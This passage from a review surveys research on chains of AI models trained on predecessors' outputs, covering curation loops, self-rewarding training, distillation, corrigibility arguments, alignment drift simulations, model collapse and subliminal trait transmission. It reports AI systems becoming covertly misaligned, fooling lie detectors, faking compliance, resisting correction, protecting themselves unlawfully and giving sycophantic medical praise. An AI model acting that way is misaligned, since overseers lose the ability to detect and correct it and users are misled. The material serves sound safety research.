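For any number of outputs, Wei and colleagues prove that the model and the preferences converge to a single end state from every starting point if

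c·(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ)·(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ·e^(4τ)

L_p limits how much a difference between two models can grow in one round of curation, and L_w limits the effect of a difference in preferences. The joint update is a contraction if the curated share is small enough given these two constants. At τ = 0.1, L_p is about 7.87 and L_w about 0.30, so the share must stay below about 12 percent to meet this condition.

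The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and often far too strict. As τ approaches zero, users choose at random and curation has no effect, yet the condition still caps the curated share at one sixth. At τ = 5, the cap is about one part in ten billion. But in experiments with τ = 5 and a curated share of 10 percent, the image model's output stayed close to an even mix for 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. Users' preferences had time to move less than a fifth of the way, so the experiments are weak evidence of where they would have settled.

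When the process does converge, the reference data and their share of the training data determine where it ends up. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the choice of reference data as a design problem. Even if users never pick a rare kind of output, its share of the final output is at least 1−c times its share of the reference data, where c is the curated fraction of the training data. To guarantee it 8 percent of the output when two thirds of the training data are curated, designers must give it 24 percent of the reference data. The designers' judgement about what to preserve thus replaces the influence of the starting point, and an error in that judgement also persists.

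*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves, under standard smoothness assumptions, that real data also stabilize a system of two models that train on each other's output. Even when the system is stable, a larger share of human-curated data for one model can make that model less aligned with its own users in the long run, because the curated data also change the other model, whose output the first model later trains on.

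### A model that grades itself

In self-rewarding training, a language model grades its own answers instead of relying on an outside judge. It trains on those grades, and the new model becomes the next grader. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which an answer's grade is the log of the probability the current model assigns to it, and a KL penalty keeps each new model close to the previous one.

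They describe the starting model by κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. This is 1 for a model that is certain of everything and large for an undecided one. Let p be the lowest probability that any model in the chain gives to its favourite answer on any prompt. After T rounds with n samples each, the proportion of prompts on which the model is still unsure of its favourite answer is at most proportional to

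(1/√n) · [ 1/√p + √κ₀/(1 + √(np))^((T−1)/2) ]

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term contains the influence of the starting model. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.25, it shrinks by a factor of about seven per round. The first term is an error floor that further rounds do not lower, although more samples per round do.

Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor start, but their bound supports this less strongly than it seems to. Since p covers every prompt and every round, including the start, κ₀ can't exceed 1/p. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

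The larger limitation is that the bound concerns the model's confidence in its most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. If η is the strength of the KL penalty, an exact update raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/η and rescales them to sum to 1. With two possible answers, this multiplies the log-odds by 1 + 1/η in every round. At η = 10, the factor is 1.1, as in the example of users who adopt the model's tastes. A model that starts by giving one answer a probability of 51 percent gives it 99 percent after 50 rounds. With a weaker penalty, as the theorem assumes, this happens sooner.

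The starting model's indecision therefore fades, while its initial leaning grows. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit any external preference. They also describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the theorem does not establish that.

Neither the grader nor the model in the penalty stays fixed in this procedure. If the penalty instead measured distance from the first model, the log-odds would follow

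Lₖ₊₁ = L₀ + Lₖ/η

At η = 10, the model would settle at 51.1 percent instead of approaching certainty. With a penalty weaker than η = 1, the log-odds would still diverge. Identifying the correct answer requires outside evidence, such as problems with checkable solutions, which no penalty of this kind would provide.

### Students that start afresh and students that inherit

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, and the student can then teach the next model. In *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026) use methods from statistical physics to study a very simple version of this process. Each request is either harmless or hazardous, and the model either answers or refuses it. Reliability is the probability of answering a harmless request, and safety is the probability of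 refusing a hazardous one. Each student combines its own initial tendency with a push of strength g toward the teacher's response.

Suppose first that every student starts from the same initial state. Let m be the probability of answering a harmless request minus the probability of refusing it. From one generation to the next, m follows mₖ₊₁ = a·mₖ + b exactly, where a and b depend on g and on the student's initial tendency, and a is always below 1. If an untaught student answers 73 percent of harmless requests and g is 1, a is about 0.68, and reliability settles at 85 percent regardless of the first teacher. At g = 3, reliability settles at 88 percent, but a rises to 0.992, so half of the first teacher's influence remains after about 90 generations. Safety behaves the same way.

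The shared initial state is the fixed reference. Yi and colleagues also consider students that start with all of their teacher's parameters. The teacher's tendency then affects the student twice, through the copied parameters and through the training. At g = 1, a small imbalance between answering and refusing grows by about 18 percent per generation, and the first model determines the outcome. If it answers 90 percent of harmless requests and refuses 60 percent of hazardous ones, its descendants approach perfect behaviour on both. If it refuses only 40 percent of hazardous requests but still answers 90 percent of harmless ones, its descendants end up answering everything.

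Students that are smaller than their teachers may inherit only part of this tendency. In the model, each student loses a fraction α of the teacher's parameters, and the critical value is

tanh(g)/(1 + tanh(g))

or about 43 percent at g = 1. Above it, every chain ends with models that answer half of all requests at random, harmless or not. Below it, behaviour settles at a stable level, and the first model still determines whether the chain tends to answer or refuse each kind of request.

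An earlier version by Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, covers weak teaching, where g is small. It adds that when students start with a strong tendency to answer everything or to refuse everything, the ability to tell hazardous requests from harmless ones may survive only if the first teacher has enough of it. Near that threshold, a small difference in the first teacher's ability can decide whether the chain keeps or loses it.

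Both papers support their models with data on single systems whose refusal thresholds other researchers had varied. The data fit the predicted trade-off between reliability and safety, but they don't cover successive generations of models, so they can't be used to test the predicted critical loss rate or the threshold for the first teacher. Testing those predictions would require experiments on chains of models.

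## Arguments and simulations: do small errors in goals correct themselves?

In the models of inherited goals discussed so far, errors stayed small only when there was a fixed reference outside the chain, such as real data, a saved copy of the original reward, or judges whose tastes never changed. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) argues that the designers in the chain can correct the errors themselves. If that is right, the first system's goal only has to be roughly correct.

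### A designer that wants its mistakes fixed

An agent is corrigible, in Christiano's broad sense, if it helps its overseer find and fix its mistakes, stay informed and in control, and tries to keep this true in future. Most designers prefer successors that share their own goals, so they pass on any distortion they have inherited, but a corrigible designer prefers successors that share the overseer's goals. It may have only a rough idea of those goals, but it can still tell that the overseer would like that idea to become more accurate.

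Christiano compares the first kind of chain to walking on a balance beam, where any slip may end in a fall, and the second to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead back to the path. The ravine is usually called a basin of attraction.

In the recurrence e(k+1) ≤ a·e(k) + b, let e be the distance between a designer's goal and the overseer's. The argument then has four premises:

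1. The designer understands its overseer well enough to know that the overseer wants the remaining errors fixed.
2. It acts on this even where its own goal differs from the overseer's.
3. The designer and the overseer can together find and repair a share r of the error that the designer inherited.
4. No single handover adds an error large enough to make the first three premises false.

If all four hold, a is 1−r and the error levels off at b/r, which is 0.1 for r = 0.1 and b = 0.01. If the basin extends to an error of 0.3, a chain that has settled at 0.1 leaves it only if a single handover adds more than 0.21. Christiano accordingly treats failures as discrete events and worries less about slight errors. But the risk from rare events accumulates. If each handover has a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump, a chain has a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 handovers and a 37 percent chance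 for 1,000.

Christiano defends the first premise at greatest length. A system can predict, without a detailed model of human values, that people object to being misled and that they want a machine to stop when they press the off button. Smarter systems should predict this better. The second premise fails for some designs. If an agent defers only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in values can turn the two into adversaries. Christiano would therefore build agents that follow the overseer's short-term preferences, which include wanting the agent to defer. On the fourth premise, Christiano concedes that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the ravine, and that designers must make such changes unlikely. Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal".

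In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024) accepts the basin of attraction but doubts that training on people's immediate preferences will produce deference. Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make corrigibility an agent's only goal. Nearly every other useful goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal from change, so removing those goals should strengthen the second premise. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed up the proposal.

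Getting an agent merely to accept correction may be easier. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes how to turn nearly any goal into one that allows updates. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates at no cost, and it myopically pursues that predicted reward. Because it predicts rewards as if no update will happen, the agent gains nothing by resisting one. The resulting goals also discourage deliberate self-modification, and they produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models prompted with them. But an agent that only tolerates correction doesn't repair its own errors, so r depends on what the overseer notices.

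### Errors that tests do not reveal

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) argues against the third premise. He objects to the plan of reaching corrigibility by finding flaws and patching them, though he calls corrigibility itself a really good target in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a conversation with Harms that Liron Shapira moderated.

A shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake will quickly find and fix leaks and drag. But the customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. No lake test reproduces that, so the builder has to work out the stresses from theory. Similarly, testing an AI system while it has little power and has learned little on the job doesn't reproduce the situation it will be in after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about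 why it does what it does.

Gillen expects developers to fix every flaw their tests can reveal and then learn nothing more from testing. Other flaws could remain hidden. For example, a system might defer to its overseer only while it believes the overseer knows more than it does. It would pass every early test and stop deferring once it became knowledgeable enough. Training can also hide flaws. Adding examples of a bad behaviour to the training data makes the behaviour go away, but developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test.

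A chain with both kinds of error can look more accurate than it is. Suppose each generation halves the visible error it inherits, keeps all of the hidden error, and adds 0.009 of visible error and 0.001 of hidden error. The visible error levels off at 0.018. The hidden error overtakes it after 18 generations and reaches 0.1 after 100, while test results stay the same.

In the comments under the essay, one reader asked why a system could not notice a new problem and report it before the problem changed its motives. Gillen agreed that this could happen with gradual changes, such as a slow realization that the overseer knows less than the system had assumed, but he expects many changes of mind to happen too quickly for the system to report them. Another reader argued that more capable systems will do more of the repair work themselves, so r could rise just as human ability runs out. According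 to Gillen, the important errors are the ones that survive a system's own reflection, and greater ability doesn't help with those. They are like the garbled reward in the engine problem, which even a manager with perfect judgement would pass on.

Gillen considers the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining flaws that tests would miss and judging by gut feeling how likely they are, and he admits that deliberately searching for flaws may exaggerate the risk. His argument gives a good reason not to infer the repair rate for hidden errors from the rate for visible ones, but it doesn't establish how large the hidden errors are. Today's models provide little evidence either way. As Harms points out in the debate, a model such as GPT-5 accepts changes to its weights because it is too weak to prevent them, so its behavior is little evidence of what a system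 able to prevent them would do.

### Errors in the overseer

So far e has measured the distance from what the overseer wants, but the overseer may be wrong. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that an overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent that may have a distorted version of the overseer's true values. People may give too much weight to a current ideology, choose advisers who confirm their beliefs, or not know which AI-written arguments are safe to listen to. If the overseer starts at a distance d from those true values, the chain can end up as far as d + b/r from them, because repairs toward what the overseer wants don't reduce d.

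Dai argues against Christiano that a corrigible AI is apparently safe only if human values have a basin of their own, in which people who start with mistaken values tend to correct them. But if that basin exists, an AI given roughly correct values directly might also end up in it, and corrigibility would lose much of its special advantage.

One commenter guessed that the basin is thin in some directions and thick in others. A system that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning might then remove them faster than it makes new ones, if its builders are careful. Dai doubted that they would be, and gave three as a generous overestimate of the number of people working full time on the relevant questions. Another commenter thought that deference at least avoids locking in the wrong values. Dai replied that an overseer with bad attitudes toward changing their mind could lock them in anyway.

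A further comment describes a slippery slope in which the AI helps shape a society and the people who grow up in it then correct the AI. Each step may seem reasonable to the people alive at the time, yet different sequences of steps could lead to very different outcomes. The curation loop of Wei and colleagues behaves this way on a small scale when users' tastes follow the model's output and there are no reference data to prevent drift.

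### Copying a goal exactly

Repair is unnecessary if copying adds no error. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI with human-level ability at all relevant tasks would make it feasible to preserve complex goals for millions of years. A digital system can keep several copies of its data, compare them regularly and overwrite any that disagree with the majority. If each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping between checks, the majority value among three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and among five about 0.001 percent.

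The same trick protects computation. Several pieces of hardware perform each part of a calculation, and the most common result goes on to the next part. For a calculation with w operations, the total work grows only to about w·log w. Both uses require discrete data and independent errors. Under those conditions b is practically zero for a chain of copies, although each copy keeps any flaws in the original goal.

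Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction only ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, and a program that runs correctly can still change a system's goals. An AI that acts in the world has to learn facts and adjust its habits. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning may shift them.

A successor with a different design has this problem from the start. Its builders cannot copy the old weights into a new architecture, so they have to instil the goal again, and having a perfect copy of the old system doesn't guarantee that they succeed. But the old system can serve as a fixed reference. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of it to judge difficult cases, and having trusted systems test any new design before it takes over. They also suggest resetting working systems often and having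 many systems vote, which removes random drift but not a bias that the systems share.

Such tests are most reliable when the testers are at least as capable as the system they examine. An institution could ensure this by never improving its AI. If it wanted more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues suggest improving them in small steps and having several testers check each decision. Error correction only protects exact copies, so the safety of a new design depends on how well it is tested before it is accepted.

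### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) propose the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable measures.

They imagine AI agents whose attitudes shift as their long-term memory fills up. Developers use lie detectors to find misaligned agents and retrain them to correct the problem, but some later drift again. Agents whose misalignment the detectors miss stay as they are, so undetected misalignment becomes more common over time.

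A simple argument for drift compares alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room. Both are very specific arrangements, and random changes tend to destroy them. But Clymer and colleagues point out that a misaligned system that performs well and fools every detector is also a very specific arrangement, so random changes should destroy that too. The argument therefore needs a reason why drift would go mostly one way.

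The counting argument offers a reason. It makes three claims about the possible settings of a network's parameters:

1. Covertly misaligned settings that perform as well as aligned ones take up far more of the space than aligned settings do.
2. Paths along which performance stays good connect the two regions, so training doesn't block the way.
3. After many training steps, a network is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

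In a two-state version, suppose that each modification makes an aligned system covertly misaligned with probability 0.01 and makes a misaligned system aligned with probability 0.0001. The chance that an initially aligned system is still aligned falls to about one half after 69 modifications. This process is a contraction, but it converges to a 1 percent chance of alignment.

Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of the three claims, and they find the indirect evidence mixed. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* found that agents' goals can drift while they work. Other researchers have found that training on harmless data can undo safety training, and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, looks mostly benign. Most known misbehaviour also resembles characters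 in the training text or actions that training rewarded, rather than goals that a model came upon by chance.

They conclude that the hypothesis probably does not hold for the language model agents of late 2025. In a small test, they trained Llama 3 70B on neutral instructions and then gave it chances to protect itself by breaking the law. Its behaviour hardly changed. With GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell again, which they could not explain. They are less sure about more capable systems. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* expresses more concern about the near future, and argues that an AI that starts with largely benign motives could develop dangerous ones during use.

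### Ten thousand agents

Clymer and colleagues built a simulation to see how quickly drift might happen. It starts with 10,000 aligned agents. Each has its own probability of becoming misaligned in any step, and each is either detectable or undetectable. Every step has three parts:

1. Aligned agents become misaligned according to their individual probabilities.
2. Developers eliminate all misaligned agents that are detectable.
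3. New, aligned agents replace them. Their drift probabilities and detectability come from values present in the current population.

The share of aligned agents fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents that drift quickly do so early, and the detectable ones disappear. After 100 steps, most of the agents still aligned typically take more than 100 steps to drift. Their average drift time therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, and the rate of drift falls.

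For a rough calculation, suppose an aligned agent drifts with probability 1/t in step t, and 5 percent of drifting agents are undetectable. If every agent is aligned at step 10, about 89 percent are aligned at step 100, 79 percent at step 1,000 and 71 percent at step 10,000. If the probability stayed at 0.1, the aligned share would be 64 percent at step 100 and below 1 percent at step 1,000. Hidden misalignment never fades in this model, so a is 1, but b shrinks over time.

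How much alignment survives depends on the starting mix of agents. In the first run, many agents had drift probabilities close to zero. When Clymer and colleagues made these agents rarer, the average drift time grew more slowly, and more undetectable misalignment built up before drift slowed.

This result assumes that new agents inherit their drift probabilities without mutation. Selection can favor the steadiest agents in the initial population, but it cannot produce steadier ones. If the lowest initial probability were 0.02, the average drift time could never exceed 50 steps, and alignment would eventually decline exponentially. The model also assumes that detectors never improve and that misaligned agents don't influence others. Better detectors would slow the decline, and agents that spread their misalignment would speed it up.

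### A detector that training can distort

The second simulation uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score. The model has only four parameters: capability, alignment, and the bias and variance of a misalignment detector. The score is capability plus the detector's reading, which is

reading = min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise)

The noise averages 1, and the variance parameter controls its spread. Occasionally the score also includes a tiny penalty for alignment, which represents training data that happen to push the model toward something else.

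Suppose there is no noise, alignment is 1, the bias is 0, and a push lowers alignment to 0.98. The reading also drops to 0.98. Raising alignment and raising the bias improve the reading equally, so gradient descent raises both by 0.01, leaving alignment at 0.99 and the bias at 0.01. The reading is 1 again, so training stops correcting. Each such push permanently lowers alignment by 0.01. After fifty pushes, alignment is 0.5 and the reading is still 1.

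Noise makes the detector biased even if nothing pushes against alignment. A perfectly aligned model sometimes gets a low reading by chance, and training responds partly by raising the bias. Because the reading is capped at 1, high readings never bring the bias back down. Later misalignment can then go unnoticed.

The outcome changes if distorting the detector has a cost. A lie detector might rely on internal representations that the model also needs for writing code, for example, so that fooling it would make the model worse at its job. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. In the version worked by hand, suppose that the penalty removes a tenth of the bias before each correction. Misalignment then follows

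e(k+1) = 0.95·e(k) + 0.01

and levels off at 0.2. Without the penalty, a is 1 and misalignment keeps growing.

The decline depends mainly on the assumption that training can change the detector as easily as it can change alignment. If the bias were fixed at zero and there were no noise, training would fully repair every push. Clymer and colleagues chose all the numbers in both simulations, so neither can predict how fast real models drift. The simulations are useful for identifying what to measure, such as how much drift rates vary between models and how much performance a model loses when it evades a detector.

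### Selection for and against alignment

Imperfect selection can favour harmful traits even if nothing pushes toward them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a simulation in which each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a separate effect on test scores. Models with higher scores contribute more to the next generation. In one version, 10 percent of the available beliefs came from a deceptive group, whose beliefs typically raised scores but had negative value. By the end, 32 percent of the beliefs in the population were deceptive. Those figures overstate the rise somewhat, because the final count includes beliefs from other groups that also raised scores despite having negative value.

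In Eicher's simulations, stronger selection had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs. Deception fell significantly only when the simulations combined better evaluators, tests that adapted to the population, and mutations that introduced new beliefs.

Selection can also favour alignment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure, so all the members of a family can fail at once. Helping people takes resources that a family could use to copy itself. But if people preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, helping insures a family against such failures, and families that do some of it grow faster in the long run. This requires people to judge accurately which systems have helped, and it stops working once systems can restore themselves well enough.

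In this model, if people evaluate systems imperfectly, punishing bad behaviour makes genuine compliance the best strategy only when penalties are moderate. Weak penalties don't deter harmful behaviour, while very strong ones give systems more to gain from faking compliance or evading control. Even with moderate penalties, alignment that depends on restrictions gradually erodes after the restrictions end, unless people continue to favour the systems that help them.

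## Experiments: models trained on their predecessors' output

Experiments on real chains of models can measure some quantities that simulations have to assume. The first such experiments tracked how well each generation reproduced the original training data. Two studies from 2026 instead gave the first model a trait, such as a preference for owls or a tendency to give reckless advice, and tracked that trait through later generations.

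### Model collapse and how to avoid it

When each generation learns only from the previous generation's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose every generation trains on a million words from its predecessor, and a certain word makes up one millionth of that text. The word has a 37 percent chance of being missing from the next training set, in which case no later generation can learn it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

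They also proved a theorem about a simple case in which each generation fits a bell curve to n random samples from the previous generation's curve. The curve's width eventually shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the distance grows because the curve's centre takes a random step in every generation with nothing to pull it back, not because the curve narrows. The centre's expected squared error rises by 1/n of the original variance each generation, which fits the inequality e(k+1) ≤ a·e(k) + b with a = 1. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the width vanishes after roughly n generations.

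Real language models deteriorated less. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained the next generation on that model's continuations of the text, and so on. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an early version of the experiment, the error rose at first and then levelled off between 12.5 and 50 percent above the first model's. When every training set kept a random 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The error may have levelled off because every generation started from the same trained model, so mistakes could be passed on only through the data.

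In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories and had each one write a new collection as large as the original. The error on held-out original stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

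Linear regression shows why. Let E be the first model's squared error. With replacement, every generation adds another E, so the nth model has an error of nE. With accumulation, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds only E/i². After 100 generations, the error is 100E with replacement and about 1.63E with accumulation, where it can never exceed (π²/6)E, or about 1.64E. Generating more data each time slows the growth under replacement but doesn't stop it. If generation i trains on i times as much data, all from its immediate predecessor, the error is about 5.2E after 100 generations and keeps growing.

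Accumulating data makes new errors smaller but does not repair old ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model is still worse than one trained only on real data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves for the bell curve that fresh real data can close this gap, even if nobody knows which data are real. Suppose the pool of data grows by equal batches and a share r of each batch is real. Batch t makes up about 1/t of the pool, so generation t multiplies the inherited error in the curve's centre by about 1 − r/t. This factor approaches 1, but the product of all the factors still goes to zero, and the estimated curve converges to the true one. The real share can even shrink over time, as long as the sum of r/t over all generations is infinite. A share that falls like 1/log t meets this condition, but one that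 falls like 1/t^0.1 does not.

However, convergence can be extremely slow when little of each batch is real. If more than half is real, doubling the number of generations halves the squared error, but if only 10 percent is real, the number of generations has to grow about 32-fold to halve it.

Later work has narrowed the original warning about model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still treats collapse as inevitable for models trained exclusively on synthetic data, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that leading developers do not train models this way. They also found eight definitions of collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating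 data avoids collapse.

Rare features can also disappear while the average error stays limited. In an experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues with pictures of faces, a chain of models trained on accumulated data kept the main differences between people but stopped producing glasses. Similarly, we cannot use the average error to determine whether a particular behaviour is growing from generation to generation.

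### Seven traits, three ways of training

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a first model on a few examples of a trait, then repeatedly trained a successor on the latest model's output. The seven traits they measured were mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which they introduced with examples of risky financial advice.

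They trained the successors in three ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, a fresh copy of the original model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to people seeking advice.
- In synthetic document training, a fresh copy learned from free-form texts that its predecessor had written.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learned from pairs of answers, with training raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. In the main version, each cycle continued from the latest model's weights.

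Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 questions. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in any cycle from the fourth onward was at least 15 points above the first trained model's. This threshold filters out most of the noise in the ratings, but it can miss slow growth. If a trait started at 50 and grew by 3 percent per cycle, it would reach only 60 after six cycles and the run would not count, even though the trait would reach 90 after 20 cycles.

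With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly held steady or faded. Given enough data, the bliss trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing. Traits sometimes grew, but this growth was sensitive to small changes in the starting data. Faith in luck grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

Roe and colleagues repeated selected fine-tuning runs with new random seeds. When they kept the same first model, 43 of 170 repeats showed amplification, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, only 1 of 170 did. The last figure may understate how common amplification is. For hopelessness, two additional examples could raise the first model's score from just over 5 to more than 40, so many of the retrained models probably had too little of the trait for it to grow.

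Synthetic documents gave similar results. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew in some runs with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50. Such small samples can easily contain too much of a trait by chance, and the next generation then learns from the excess. This process resembles the random steps of the bell curve's centre, although the experiment does not establish that chance caused the amplification.

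### Why preference training behaves differently

Continual DPO was the only method that amplified traits reliably. In experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, bliss and faith in luck grew strongly, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment, the trait that matters most for safety, grew very slightly. Faith in luck also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the original model.

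When each cycle restarted from the original model, most of the growth disappeared. Scores rose only with a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and they stopped rising after the second cycle.

A simple model explains the difference. Let D be how much more strongly the latest model leans toward the trait than the original does, measured in log-odds. In the main experiments, each cycle was one pass over at most 160 pairs of answers, so it could move the model only a limited distance s toward the trait. If each cycle continues from the last one, these steps add up, and D is about 10s after ten cycles. If each cycle restarts from the original model, only one step separates the latest model from the original, so D stays near s.

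Restarting would offer much less protection if each cycle trained for longer. DPO has a setting β that penalizes movement away from the model a cycle starts from. With unlimited pairs and training to completion, the best solution is

new model ∝ starting model × (latest model / original model)^(1/β)

where each term is the probability of an answer. Continuing from the latest model therefore multiplies D by 1 + 1/β in every cycle, while restarting multiplies it by 1/β. At β = 0.1, a value that Roe and colleagues used, these factors are 11 and 10, so the trait would explode either way. The restarts in their experiments worked partly because each round of training was short.

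### Growth at the expense of coherence

The writing usually got worse when a trait was amplified. In one fine-tuning run, the faith-in-luck score nearly reached the maximum while the answers turned into strings of lucky emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies. With DPO, the judge's coherence ratings fell less, but sentences became very short.

For supervised fine-tuning, the likely reason is that a successor learns from only a few dozen answers. Repeated phrases are easy to learn from so little text, and each generation then produces more of them for the next. The judge can still give a string of lucky emojis a high score for faith in luck. In DPO, the main version uses the original model's normal prose as the rejected answers in every cycle, so training pushes the model away from everything that distinguishes that prose, including its longer sentences.

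Roe and colleagues see this trade-off as a natural deterrent, since a model that writes nonsense is of little use, but the deterrent is incomplete. In the DPO runs where faith in luck grew and the text stayed coherent, the models also had a larger number of plausible continuations at each word, so they were not simply repeating one stock answer. Some sycophantic models trained with supervised fine-tuning wrote fluently while praising people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

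### A preference hidden in numbers

The gloom and the lucky emojis in these experiments were visible in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that traits can also pass through data with no visible connection to them, which they call subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and basic punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

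Misalignment spread in the same way. Training on insecure code had made a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned. Researchers had this teacher generate lists of numbers, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 percent of the time. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless, the rate was about 8 percent. For students of aligned teachers, it was below 1 percent.

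The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, or from closely matched ones. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why. Let Δ be the small change in the network's parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the network's answers to number problems respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student is trained to reduce the squared error, one small step moves its parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that movement with Δ is a positive multiple of |JΔ|², so it cannot be negative.

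Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore also moves it toward the teacher's other behaviors, or at worst neither toward nor away from them. The argument fails if the two start from different models, because the same parameters then do different things in each.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended this experiment from one generation to ten in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that praised owls. Each copy wrote 30,000 lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed the filter. That student then wrote the lists for the next student, so only the first three teachers saw the owl texts.

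The researchers measured the preference in two ways. They counted how often a model mentioned owls in response to 20 different prompts to pick an animal. They also used a probe, which measures how far a student's internal activity has moved from the original model's along the direction that separates the owl-preferring teachers from the original. For each lineage, they computed the direction from the other two lineages' teachers, so a student could not score well just by copying its own teacher's quirks.

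| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Probe value relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 55.6% | about 0.75 |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0.575 |

The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The first step caused the largest loss by both measures and was the only step in which the training data changed from owl texts to numbers.

The retention ratio is the probe value in one generation divided by its value in the generation before. It averaged 0.955 between generations one and five, and 0.985 between generations five and ten, so the decay slowed. One possible reason is that a preference has several components, some of which survive copying better than others. Suppose it has two components that start out equal, and that one shrinks by 50 percent in every generation and the other by 1 percent. The overall retention ratio is then 0.745 in the first step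 and 0.989 in the eleventh, because by then the preference consists almost entirely of the more durable component.

Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference eventually disappears. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the share of answers that mentioned owls. One falls by 9 percent per generation toward zero, and the other levels off at 23 percent. At generation ten, the curves predict about 22 and 25 percent. The observed value of 21.1 percent comes from 180 answers and has a sampling error of at least 3 points, so it is compatible with both. By generation 30, the curves would predict about 3 and 23 percent, so a longer experiment could easily tell them apart.

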